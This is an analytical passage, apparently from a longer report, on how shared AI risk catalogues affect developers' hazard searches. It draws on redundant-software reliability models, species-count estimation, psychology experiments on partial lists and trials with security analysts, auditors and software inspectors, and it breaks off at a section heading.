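Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, because some safety systems run two or more programs that separate teams have written for the same task. In a nuclear plant, two programs might monitor the reactor, and either could shut it down. The arrangement fails only if both programs fail at once. In the 1980s many engineers assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

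Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the first formal account of why this doesn't follow. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the model in terms of a "difficulty function", θ(*x*), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input *x*. To apply it to hazards, let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen developer misses hazard *x*. If two developers work separately, the chance that both miss that hazard is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all hazards gives:

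chance that both miss = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so the chance that two developers both miss a hazard is at least the square of the average chance that one developer misses it. The two are equal only if every hazard is equally hard to find. With more developers, the chance that all of them miss a hazard is the mean of a higher power of θ, the chance that one developer misses a given hazard. The gap between this mean and the same power of the average θ usually widens as developers are added.

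Two friends who proofread the same letter in separate rooms can miss the same mistakes without influencing each other. If one overlooks a mistake, it was probably hard to see, so the other has probably overlooked it too.

Two programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues give a contrived example with five inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. With independent failures, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. In the example, they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

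Suppose that half of the 100 hazards are easy to detect, with each of the five developers having a 0.55 chance of finding each one, and half are hard to detect, with a chance of 0.05. Each developer still finds 30 without a list, but together the five find only about 60 instead of 83, because they keep finding the same easy ones.

A catalogue's effect also changes when some hazards are easier to find than others. Easy hazards are more likely to be listed, so suppose the list names all 50 easy hazards and ten of the hard ones. As before, developers with the list find 90% of what is on it, and their chance of finding anything else falls by two thirds. Joint coverage then rises slightly, from 60 to 63. The group loses few off-list hazards because hardly any developers were finding them without the list.

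With the list, the five searchers together find more hazards in total but fewer of the 40 that are not on it, about three instead of nine. If the off-list hazards they miss as a result matter more than the listed ones they gain, the group is worse off with the list.

The MIT repository gives a rough idea of how much hazards vary in how hard they are to find. According to the supplementary tables by Slattery and colleagues, the share of source documents that mention a subdomain ranges from 3% to 63%, with an average of about 35%. If all 24 subdomains were equally common, five documents picked at random would together miss about 2.7 of them on average, compared with about 4.5 given the actual shares. This is only an analogy for developers' searches, since many of the documents had a narrow purpose and were not meant to cover every risk.

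### The Knight-Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they presumed to be correct. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Littlewood and colleagues considered the evidence against independence overwhelming.

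Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three versions from their experiment would perform if the majority decided the output. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, several versions did better on average than one.

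Engineers have argued ever since about what this implies. Many, especially in the United States, have cited the experiment as a reason not to pay for several versions. Littlewood and colleagues consider that argument incomplete because it leaves out the gain in reliability. Knight and Leveson, who answered their critics in 1990, had limited their own conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", as quoted on Ganssle's engineering blog. Experimenters in such studies have often relied on students and small programs to get enough versions for statistics, so the results may not carry over to industry.

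Engineers also disagree about whether developing several versions is worthwhile. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, describe opponents who think that better engineering of a single version would achieve as much with less complexity, and supporters who reply that nobody has proved this. Airbus used different software versions in the A320 family. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers. Boeing saw that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

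AI developers face a similar choice. If they never shared their findings, their searches might overlap less, but they couldn't learn from each other's discoveries. The experiment suggests that several searchers are worth having even when their blind spots overlap, and that keeping them apart is not enough to make those blind spots independent. It does not measure how much hazard searches overlap, since a program that fails on a test case is quite different from a team that fails to think of a danger.

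### Different methods and different lists

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all teams as if they worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so a hazard can be hard to find by method A and easy by method B. For one developer using each method:

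chance that both miss = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same hazards tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if each method tends to catch what the other misses, and the two developers then do better than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues think a positive covariance is more likely in practice. Even with a positive covariance, two different methods do better than the same method used twice, provided that all the methods are equally good on average and their difficulty functions differ.

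A shared catalogue can make developers miss the same hazards, because it makes some hazards harder to find than others. In the original example, every hazard is equally hard to find without the list. With it, the average chance of a miss falls from 0.70 to 0.42, but listed hazards become easy for every developer to find and unlisted ones become hard.

Developers could keep most of the benefit by using different lists. The table shows this for two developers and the same 100 hazards. Each list names 60 of them, and detection rates are again 90% for hazards on a developer's own list and 10% for the rest.

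| Lists | Each developer finds | Both together find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 51 |
| The same list | 58 | 67 |
| Two lists with 36 hazards in common | 58 | 82 |
| Two lists with 20 hazards in common | 58 | 93 |

Chance would produce an overlap of 36, and the smallest possible overlap is 20. Each developer finds the same number of hazards in all three cases with a list, so the totals differ only because of how much the lists overlap. Five developers with five lists that overlapped only by chance would find about 99 of the 100 hazards, compared with 76 if they all used the same list and 83 if they used none.

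Real catalogues would do worse than this, because they share sources and authors and so overlap more than they would by chance, and because none of them includes hazards that nobody has written about. The example still adds to the case for combining catalogues built from different kinds of material.

Littlewood and Miller also proved that when there are fewer methods than teams, all else being equal, it is best to use every method and spread them as evenly as possible across the teams. With three methods and five teams, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. This result holds for systems that work as long as one version does. Joint coverage works the same way, because only one developer needs to find a hazard for it to be covered.

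Littlewood and colleagues point out that when two out of three votes are needed, using different methods can sometimes do worse than using the same method three times. If a hazard counted only after two of three companies had reported it, variety could therefore be a disadvantage, because a hazard that only one company's method could reveal would never count.

Using different methods also doesn't help if one of them is bad enough. If one of two developers gave up a good catalogue for an obscure one, it might find different hazards but far fewer of them, and the pair could find more in total if both used the good one. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same mathematics to techniques for finding faults in a single program, which is closer to searching for hazards. There too, the result depends on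 how effective each technique is and how often the techniques miss the same faults.

A shared catalogue could improve each developer's hazard search but also make the developers' searches more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

### Estimating how many categories nobody has found

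These models assume a known number of hazards, but nobody knows the real total. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. One tool they use is Chao2, an estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao, which uses the rare finds to estimate how many species the surveys have missed. The more species turn up in only one survey, the more have probably been missed.

Let *m* be the number of surveys, *Q*₁ the number of species seen in exactly one survey and *Q*₂ the number seen in exactly two. The estimated number of unseen species is:

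((*m* − 1) / *m*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

The five developers without a list can serve as a check on the Chao2 formula. On average, 36 hazards would be found by exactly one developer and 31 by exactly two. The formula gives 0.8 × 36² / (2 × 31), or about 17, which matches the number all five missed. It is this accurate because every hazard is equally easy to find. When half are easy to find and half are hard, the formula gives about 7, although all five missed 40. For this reason, statisticians treat Chao2 as a lower bound.

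For the MIT repository, the source documents correspond to surveys and the subdomains to species. The supplementary tables by Slattery and colleagues show that no subdomain appears in only one document and only AI welfare appears in exactly two. So *Q*₁ is 0, *Q*₂ is 1, and the estimated number of unseen subdomains is zero.

We can't conclude that the taxonomy is complete, because the researchers fitted the subdomains to the documents, whereas ecologists can't redraw the boundaries between species to fit the animals they catch. The researchers would often have put an unusual risk from a single document into a broad existing subdomain, so it wouldn't count as a rare find.

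The estimate therefore depends heavily on how finely the categories are divided. If each of the 1,725 entries counted as its own category, every category would appear in exactly one document, so *Q*₂ would be 0. The usual variant of the formula for that case, which replaces *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂) with *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1) / 2, would then give almost 1.5 million unseen categories. Neither that figure nor an estimate of zero is a useful guide to how many categories are really missing.

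Copying between sources also pushes the estimate down. If someone copied the five developers' lists and counted the copies as five more searches, every listed hazard would appear at least twice. *Q*₁ would fall to zero, and so would the estimate, even though the developers had missed 17 hazards. Some of the source documents repeat or draw on earlier ones, which has a similar but weaker effect.

Among the 43 documents in the repository's first version, AI welfare appeared in one and no subdomain appeared in exactly two. For those numbers, the variant formula again estimates that no subdomains are missing. The team has since added multi-agent risks as a new subdomain, so that estimate would have been too low by at least one.

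A more informative estimate would need several teams to search separately and record specific hazards, and someone outside the teams to decide afterwards which entries described the same hazard. The estimate would still be too low if some hazards were very hard to find.

### How far the search beyond the list falls

None of these models can show how much less developers search beyond a list once they have one. In the five-developer example, the drop from 0.3 to 0.1 is an assumption, and the conclusion reverses if the drop is only to 0.2. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the software models. Estimating the difficulty of a single input would require running many independently written programs on it, and real projects rarely have more than a few. The equivalent for hazards would be to have many developers search for a danger that the experimenter already knew about.

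A catalogue could either shrink or expand a team's search for hazards it doesn't list. Suppose that a team has ten weeks and, without a catalogue, would spend six of them on hazards that the catalogue names. If the catalogue cuts that to three weeks, the team has seven weeks left for everything else instead of four, and both individual and joint coverage could rise. But if the catalogue has so many entries that checking them takes nine weeks, the team has only one week left. Reading the list may also make it harder for people to think of anything different, or make them feel that they have already done enough, however much time is left.

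A team has little reason to keep searching for hazards if its manager accepts a completed checklist as proof of diligence, but more reason if the manager asks for hazards that aren't on the list. The same catalogue could therefore lower joint coverage in one group of companies and raise it in another, and only observing people at work can show which is more common.

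## Laboratory experiments on partial lists

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how incomplete lists affect the people who read them. Participants in their experiments judged why a car won't start, recalled words or designed coffee cups, but did not search for AI hazards. Lists led people to think of fewer things in some experiments and more in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether a list gives specific examples or broad categories.

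### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure, such as a car that won't start, and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

In one experiment, 93 college students saw a tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw only three of the six named branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch causes. All the groups read a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

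Students who allowed for the missing branches would have added the share of those branches to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates, along with those of professional car mechanics who did the same task:

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | Actual "other" on the short tree |
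|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

On the first short tree, the students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other". They spread the rest over the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which may be a slight overstatement. On the same short tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", so their experience seems to have helped. But they still missed more than half, and only 29 mechanics took part across both versions of the tree.

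In another study, Slovic and colleagues found that people again gave too little weight to the "other" category. People who saw a short tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely than people who saw a longer one did. A shorter list can therefore make the total danger look smaller.

### The "other risks" row

A risk register is a table in which an organisation records its risks, usually with an estimate and a responsible person for each. Suppose an AI developer's register has one row for each of the four specified systemic risks and a last row for "other risks", and the developer divides its testing time according to how much danger it sees in each row. The car experiment suggests that the last row will get too little time, even if everyone on the team knows that the list is incomplete.

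The number of rows on a list also affects people's estimates. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was split into two. Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people's estimates lean towards equal shares for all the events on a list. They suspect that people start from equal shares and adjust too little.

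If a list has four named risks and one "other" row, and each row starts with an equal share, "other" starts with 20%. If the developer split "other" into four rows, the same hazards would start with 50%. In the MIT repository, equal shares would give the three subdomains on discrimination and toxicity 12.5% together, and the single subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons about 4%.

### Why people neglect what a list leaves out

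Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the neglect of "all other problems":

- Availability: people don't think of the missing causes.
- Ambiguity: people think of them but file them under a branch that is still there.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They gave people cover stories that made the tree more or less credible, and separately observed which causes people could think of. They concluded that availability and ambiguity, but not credibility, explained the effect.

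The categories in a risk catalogue could be ambiguous. For example, a reviewer might file the hazard of uniform planting advice under "overreliance and unsafe use" and leave the "other" row empty, so nobody asks what happens when all the crops fail at once. A reminder to think more broadly wouldn't help, because the reviewer has already thought of the hazard.

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description usually seems more probable when it names specific possibilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

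Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probability of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered exactly the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

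The researchers also asked 148 medical students whether a patient with a fever and a headache should have a brain scan. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other causes. A list can therefore change people's decisions about what to test for as well as their estimates.

Naming examples does not always make a category seem more likely, however. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski found no sign of the increase that support theory predicts. They suggest that people interpret a category through its typical members. In 2004, Sloman and other colleagues reported that naming unusual examples could even make the category seem less likely. A developer that listed a few strange hazards in its "other risks" row might therefore take the row less seriously. The hazards missing from catalogues could well look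 strange, if catalogues tend to include the obvious ones first.

### Seeing some items makes the rest harder to recall

The fault-tree experiments mostly measured how much weight people gave to missing causes, while memory researchers have measured whether people can still think of missing items.

In 1968 Norman Slamecka asked people to study a list of words and recall as many as they could. He showed some of them half of the words again as hints. According to Lehmer's dissertation on the subject, Slamecka expected the hints to help. But people who got hints recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who didn't. Psychologists call this part-list cueing impairment.

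The effect has held up well. Pepe, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Deceitful Hints*, combined 109 samples totalling 5,605 participants and found a medium-sized impairment (by convention, about half a standard deviation). Its size did not depend significantly on the number of hints or the time allowed for recall. It was smaller when there was a longer delay between studying the list and recalling it.

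Researchers disagree about why hints impair recall. One explanation is that people recall words in an order of their own, which the hints disrupt. Another is that the hints suppress the memory of the other words. If disruption is the cause, people should recover once the hints are gone, whereas suppression could last. Some experimenters have found that the impairment persists in a second test without hints. The effect also depends on how people learned the words, and under some conditions hints improve recall.

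Experiments on general knowledge are more relevant here than those on memorised lists, because a safety team does not memorise a list of hazards and then recite it. Pepe and colleagues describe mixed results from these experiments. Foos and Clark (2000) found that hints made it harder to recall the names of celebrities but not of US states, whereas Rhodes and Castel (2008) found that hints impaired recall of states too. Kelley and Parihar (2018) tested categories including planets, signs of the zodiac and Harry Potter novels, and found that hints hurt recall in some and helped in others.

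Watkins and Allender (1987) found that hints impaired recall of general knowledge only when the hints came from the same category as the items people were trying to recall. If that is also true of hazards, a list of cyberattacks would make it harder to think of another kind of cyberattack, but not of a risk to the labour market. A catalogue would then most hinder the search for unlisted hazards that resemble the listed ones.

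### Copying an example along with its flaws

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith published experiments in which student designers, working alone, came up with ideas for a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, and they tended to repeat its main features, flaws included, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular ones.

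Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, which they defined as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces (quoted in *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation*, 2022). According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, they found the effect with four design problems. They also found it among experienced designers, and later researchers have tested mechanical engineers, industrial designers and people who teach engineering design.

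Other results are less consistent. Some researchers found that people who saw an example produced fewer ideas, and others did not. *To copy or not to copy* describes attempts to prevent copying by warning people about an example's flaws. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg reported in 2005 that explicit instructions to avoid the flawed features largely worked, whereas Jansson and Smith's instructions had not. *Idea fixation in design* points out that much of the early evidence came from studies using pictures. Risk catalogues, however, are mostly text.

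Copying a hazard from a catalogue is usually useful, since the hazard may be real, but a team may also copy incidental features of the examples. If every example of misuse in a catalogue involves one malicious person, the team may build its own scenarios, which the EU Code requires, around one malicious person too. It would then be less likely to think of thousands of well-meaning farmers who all follow the same bad advice.

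### When other people's ideas help

Research on brainstorming suggests the opposite. In *Cognitive Stimulation in Brainstorming* (2000), Karen Dugosh, Paul Paulus and colleagues had people brainstorm alone while a tape of other people's ideas played. The listeners produced more ideas during and after the tape, though the effect depended on how they attended to it and what was on it. Dugosh and Paulus reported in 2005 that many ideas helped more than a few, and common ideas more than rare ones. This is encouraging for catalogues, which contain many common ideas.

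Bernard Nijstad, Wolfgang Stroebe and Hein Lodewijkx (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, varied the range of ideas that people saw. People who saw ideas from many categories produced ideas in more categories, while those who saw ideas from only a few produced more ideas within each category. The range of a catalogue may therefore matter more than its length, and the MIT repository covers a wide range.

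These findings conflict with the memory experiments less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. In part-list experiments, researchers count only the words missing from the hints, which are fixed in number, whereas in brainstorming experiments they can count a small variation on someone else's idea as a new one. For example, a team that reads about phishing emails might add phishing by text message and by telephone, which could count as two new ideas but would hardly widen the team's search.

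### Categories, timing and groups

The evidence is clearest for the difference between showing people categories and showing them examples. In *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets* (1973), Roediger gave people lists of words that belonged to categories. People who later saw the category names and some of the words recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who saw only the category names. Further experiments suggest that people usually recall more with one example per category than with no hints, but that several examples reduce this benefit.

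In the MIT repository, the subdomains correspond to category names and the entries to examples. A team that read only the subdomains would avoid most of the interference, but some of those labels are very vague. Reading one or two varied examples under each label might work better than reading only the labels or all the entries, though none of these experiments tested that on hazards.

The evidence is less clear on whether people should see a list before or after trying to think of their own ideas. In *Providing timely examples improves the quantity and quality of generated ideas* (2015), Pao Siangliulue and colleagues tested 97 people online. People who saw examples at regular intervals produced fewer ideas than those who saw none. Those who saw examples when they seemed to be stuck produced the most, and those who could ask for examples produced the most novel ideas. This favours letting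 a team run out of its own ideas before it opens the catalogue.

Chinmay Kulkarni and colleagues found something different in *Early and repeated exposure to examples improves creative work* (2012). They asked 81 people to draw animals for an alien planet. People who saw examples early produced more creative drawings, but examples also made the drawings more alike. The greater similarity is probably the more important result for a hazard search, where coverage matters more than creativity. A developer's list can contain many dull ideas and still be useful if it includes the hazard that everyone else missed.

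Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that people who brainstorm aloud in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, once the experimenters pool the individual lists and remove duplicates. This was mainly because only one person in a group can talk at a time. The pooled count measures joint coverage on a small scale, but most experiments that give people examples report only averages per person, so they can't show whether people who saw the same examples went on to have the same new ideas.

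For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other. A shared catalogue could likewise improve individual developers' hazard searches while making them more alike, although writing a story, unlike searching for hazards, has no right answers.

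### What carries over to a safety team

Of these findings, the neglect of "other" probably applies best to developers' hazard searches. It affected mechanics and doctors as well as students, and it did not depend on poor memory for a list, since people had the diagram or the diagnoses in front of them. Developers may have weeks instead of minutes, but the extra time helps only if they spend some of it on the "other risks" row, which someone may still fill in within a minute.

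Part-list cueing probably carries over less well, because a team does not have to rely on what it can remember in one sitting. It can consult incident reports, test results and colleagues, and a later bug report may bring back an idea that the catalogue blocked. The effect is most likely to matter in a workshop where people call out hazards with the catalogue open in front of them.

Design fixation falls in between. Writing a scenario for how a model might cause harm is a kind of design task, and experienced designers also copy examples. But the student designers worked alone, while a safety team usually has reviewers and writes several drafts. Reviewers who have read the same catalogue may overlook the same things, so outside reviewers would be a better safeguard.

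None of these experiments measures how far a catalogue lowers each developer's chance of finding an off-list hazard, which is the number required for the models of several developers. An impairment of half a standard deviation can't be converted into that number, because the size of a standard deviation differs between tasks. Trials with analysts and real catalogues come closer to measuring it.

These experiments could not include hazards that nobody has ever noticed. Participants mostly had to think of words they had studied or car faults they already knew about. A developer may face a hazard that no one can recall because no one has seen it before. The team might discover it by watching a model behave strangely in a test, so a catalogue's largest effect on such hazards may come from the tests it leads the team to run.

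## Trials in which analysts worked with and without a catalogue

Security analysts, auditors and software inspectors look for problems that nobody has pointed out to them, and many work from lists. In several trials, researchers gave such a list to only some participants. These tasks resemble a developer's hazard search more closely than recalling words does.

### A remote control tower

The most relevant experiments come from air traffic management. In *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (2023), Labunets, Massacci and colleagues gave participants two days to identify threats to a remotely operated tower and security controls to counter them. Controllers in such a tower use cameras and radar to direct traffic at distant airports.

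Some analysts used a catalogue that Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, had written for air traffic management. Others used a general computer security catalogue from the German Federal Office for Information Security.

| | Domain-specific catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | about 2,500 pages |

In May 2014, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies did the task alone, five with each catalogue and five with none. Two independent security experts marked everyone's threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Work that was not specific to the tower earned a 2, and work that was specific earned a 4. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, her doctoral thesis, lists each person's results, which give these averages:

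| | No catalogue | General | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 14.0 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Mark for threats | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Controls listed | 24.0 | 26.6 | 39.0 |
| Mark for controls | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Years of work experience | 13.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

People with the domain-specific catalogue did best. People with the general catalogue did about as well as people with none, even though they had 621 threats to choose from. The people without a catalogue had almost three times as much work experience as the others, so if experience helps, these averages understate the benefit of both catalogues. The groups were also so small that removing the best participant from the domain-specific group would lower its average mark for threats from 3.6 to 3.25.

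A long list of threats was not necessarily good. Three professionals each listed 24 threats, and their average marks were 5, 4 and 2.5. Labunets and colleagues chose not to measure success by the number of threats, because anyone with a catalogue can copy out entries whether or not they are relevant. The same objection applies to any trial that counts hazards.

The participant with the top mark had used the domain-specific catalogue. One assessor explained that this was the only entry with a threat "relating to ATM [air traffic management] (loss of aircraft separation)". If the assessor was right, only one of 15 people who assessed a control tower mentioned that aircraft might come too close together. That threat counts towards the group's joint coverage but hardly changes the average per person.

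### Students with no knowledge of air traffic

Three months earlier, 18 master's students had done the same task in pairs, five pairs with the domain-specific catalogue and four with the general one. No pair worked without a catalogue, so this experiment can compare only the two catalogues.

The assessors' marks were similar. For threats, the pairs averaged 3.3 with the domain-specific catalogue and 3.1 with the general one. For controls, they averaged 3.3 and 3.6 respectively. The students nevertheless considered the domain-specific catalogue more useful.

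Analysts listed about 30 threats per pair with the domain-specific catalogue and 32 with the general one, although one catalogue contained almost 20 times as many threats as the other. A developer may therefore not get more out of a repository just because it has more entries.

Two pairs with the domain-specific catalogue listed 35 and 53 threats, more than the 32 it contains. They may have thought of new threats or counted the same threat several times for different parts of the tower. The published counts don't separate threats that were in the catalogues from those that weren't, so they can't show whether either catalogue made people less likely to look beyond it.

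### Which hypotheses the experiments supported

Labunets and colleagues tested three hypotheses. The table gives the average marks for the two groups in each comparison.

| Hypothesis | Threats | Controls | Result for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices do better with a domain-specific catalogue than with a general one | 3.33 and 3.08 | 3.27 and 3.58 | not supported |
| Security experts do better with a catalogue than without | 4.12 and 2.80 | 3.75 and 2.80 | supported |
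| Air traffic experts with a catalogue do as well as security experts without one | 2.50 and 2.80 | 2.50 and 2.80 | inconclusive |

The last hypothesis would be the most convenient for companies, because security experts are scarce. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, had reported that non-experts with catalogues produced results as good as those of security experts without them. The tests in the 2023 paper found no clear difference between the groups, but also did not establish that their marks were equivalent, which the researchers defined as within 0.7 of a point. The 2023 paper's more cautious reading is better, because failing to find a difference among 11 people does not show that there isn't one.

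The result for security experts looks strong, but it depends on four people with a catalogue and five without. The only group of four that fits the published averages is the four catalogue users with the highest marks overall, yet the table in Labunets's thesis lists two of them as having no security knowledge. It also lists a catalogue user with security knowledge whom the comparison must have counted as a non-expert. Either the table contains mistakes or the researchers defined expertise differently for the comparison.

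Under the grouping in the thesis's table, security experts with a catalogue average 4.0 for threats and 3.5 for controls, compared with 2.9 and 3.0 for those without one. The catalogue users still do better, but only seven people remain in the comparison and the gap for controls is about half as large. Non-experts with a catalogue now average 2.8 for both threats and controls, close to the security experts without one. The experiment is therefore some evidence that catalogues help experts, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

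### Novices look for threats and experts check their own

Before the experiments, the researchers held four group interviews with a total of 20 air traffic professionals, who had worked for 17.5 years on average. One wanted a comprehensive catalogue that people could start from before adding their own threats, which would make it a seed list. Others preferred to brainstorm first, and one of them found a catalogue more useful "in retrospect, to check what you thought".

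Labunets and colleagues concluded that novices use catalogues mainly to find threats, while experts use them to agree on wording and check for omissions. Comments after the experiments fit this account. Security experts complained that the suggestions in both catalogues were too generic. Novices were happier with what they found but worried about navigating the catalogues. One participant had read only the titles in the domain-specific catalogue and said that this had produced "enough content". This may be efficient, but people who quickly find enough to hand in may also stop searching too soon.

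An expert who writes down her own ideas before opening the catalogue has an independent list, which a novice who starts with the catalogue never makes. If five developers all worked like the expert, the catalogue could not influence their first lists, and any differences between those lists would remain. The experiments did not test this, because participants with a catalogue had it from the start.

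The only comment about people converging on the same items came from a professional who worked without a catalogue and had watched neighbours use the general one. This person said the neighbours got lost in its pages and always came up with "the same two or three items". An onlooker's impression is weak evidence, and the five people with that catalogue each handed in between 9 and 27 threats. But it suggests how a huge catalogue could narrow a search, if people who can't find their way around it all end up on the same few pages.

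### Fraud questionnaires in auditing

Auditors call warning signs of fraud, such as a dishonest manager, "red flags". Some firms turn these signs into questionnaires so that auditors don't overlook any.

Karen Pincus tested a questionnaire listing warning signs of fraud in *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud* (1989). Auditors assessed the risk of fraud, with or without the questionnaire, in a case that involved fraud and one that did not. Those who used it considered a broader and more uniform set of signs. The two groups judged the risk about equally well in the case without fraud, but auditors with the questionnaire did worse than those without in the fraud case.

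In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (2004), Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Some auditors also received a standard audit programme, a list of usual tests, and they planned less effective tests than those who had to design their own. A safety team could likewise plan less effective tests if it started from a standard set of model evaluations and adapted it too little to the hazard.

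One possible explanation is that reassuring answers make alarming ones seem less serious. Suppose a questionnaire has 40 questions and a company's answers to five of them are worrying. An auditor without the questionnaire might notice only those five problems and become suspicious, while an auditor with it also records 35 reassuring answers. A developer who writes "no concern" beside 22 of the 24 MIT subdomains could likewise take the other two less seriously.

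Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, found some support for this explanation. She gave senior auditors irrelevant information about a client, and those using a decision aid lowered their estimates of the fraud risk more than those without one.

A prompt about people's goals may work better. According to the dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more relevant fraud risks when prompted to link red flags to the goals of the client's managers. In a hazard search, developers could similarly ask who might want to misuse a model and what they would gain, instead of only ticking off "misuse". This would help less with accidents, such as thousands of farmers following the same bad advice, because nobody intends them.

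Pincus's result is the best evidence in these trials that a list can make people's searches wider and more alike. But her auditors were weighing signs of a danger they already knew about. A developer also has to discover what the dangers are, and two developers would not necessarily think of the same hazards just because auditors with a list considered similar signs.

### Checklists and divided reading in software inspection

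Software inspectors read a document, such as a description of what a program must do, and look for faults in it. Inspection suits experiments because researchers can know in advance which faults the document contains, so they can measure the share of those faults that a whole team finds, which is the team's joint coverage.

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili did this in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). They divided 48 graduate students into teams of three and compared three ways of reading:

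- Ad hoc: reviewers used their own judgement, helped only by a general classification of faults.
- Checklist: every member of the team worked through the same detailed list of questions.
- Scenarios: each member followed a different procedure, aimed at one class of fault such as inconsistent data types or missing functions.

Teams with scenarios found about 35% more faults than the other teams. Teams with checklists did no better than ad hoc teams. Teams gained nothing overall from meeting to combine their results, because they lost about as many faults in the meetings as they discovered there.

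Reviewers with a scenario were better than the others at finding the faults it targeted, and no worse at finding the rest. This result comes closest to measuring how much less people search beyond a list once they have one, which the model of five developers had to assume. Porter and colleagues found no drop, but their scenarios were procedures for reading a document, not lists of known hazards. Their ad hoc reviewers also had a classification to work from, so no group in the experiment worked without any aid.

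Later experiments gave mixed results. Porter and Votta (1998) repeated theirs with 18 professional developers and again found that scenarios worked better. Pierfrancesco Fusaro, Filippo Lanubile and Giuseppe Visaggio (1997) found no significant advantage among students, and neither did Kristian Sandahl and colleagues (1998). In Sandahl's experiment, the number of faults people found depended more on which document they read than on how they read it. The 35% gain is therefore not a reliable guide to what other teams could expect.

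In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), Björn Regnell, Per Runeson and Thomas Thelin tested whether people given different instructions find different faults. Ten students read a document as a user would, ten as a designer would and ten as a tester would. The three groups did not differ significantly in which faults they found. Developers could therefore use three different catalogues or methods and still overlook the same hazards.

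### Farsight

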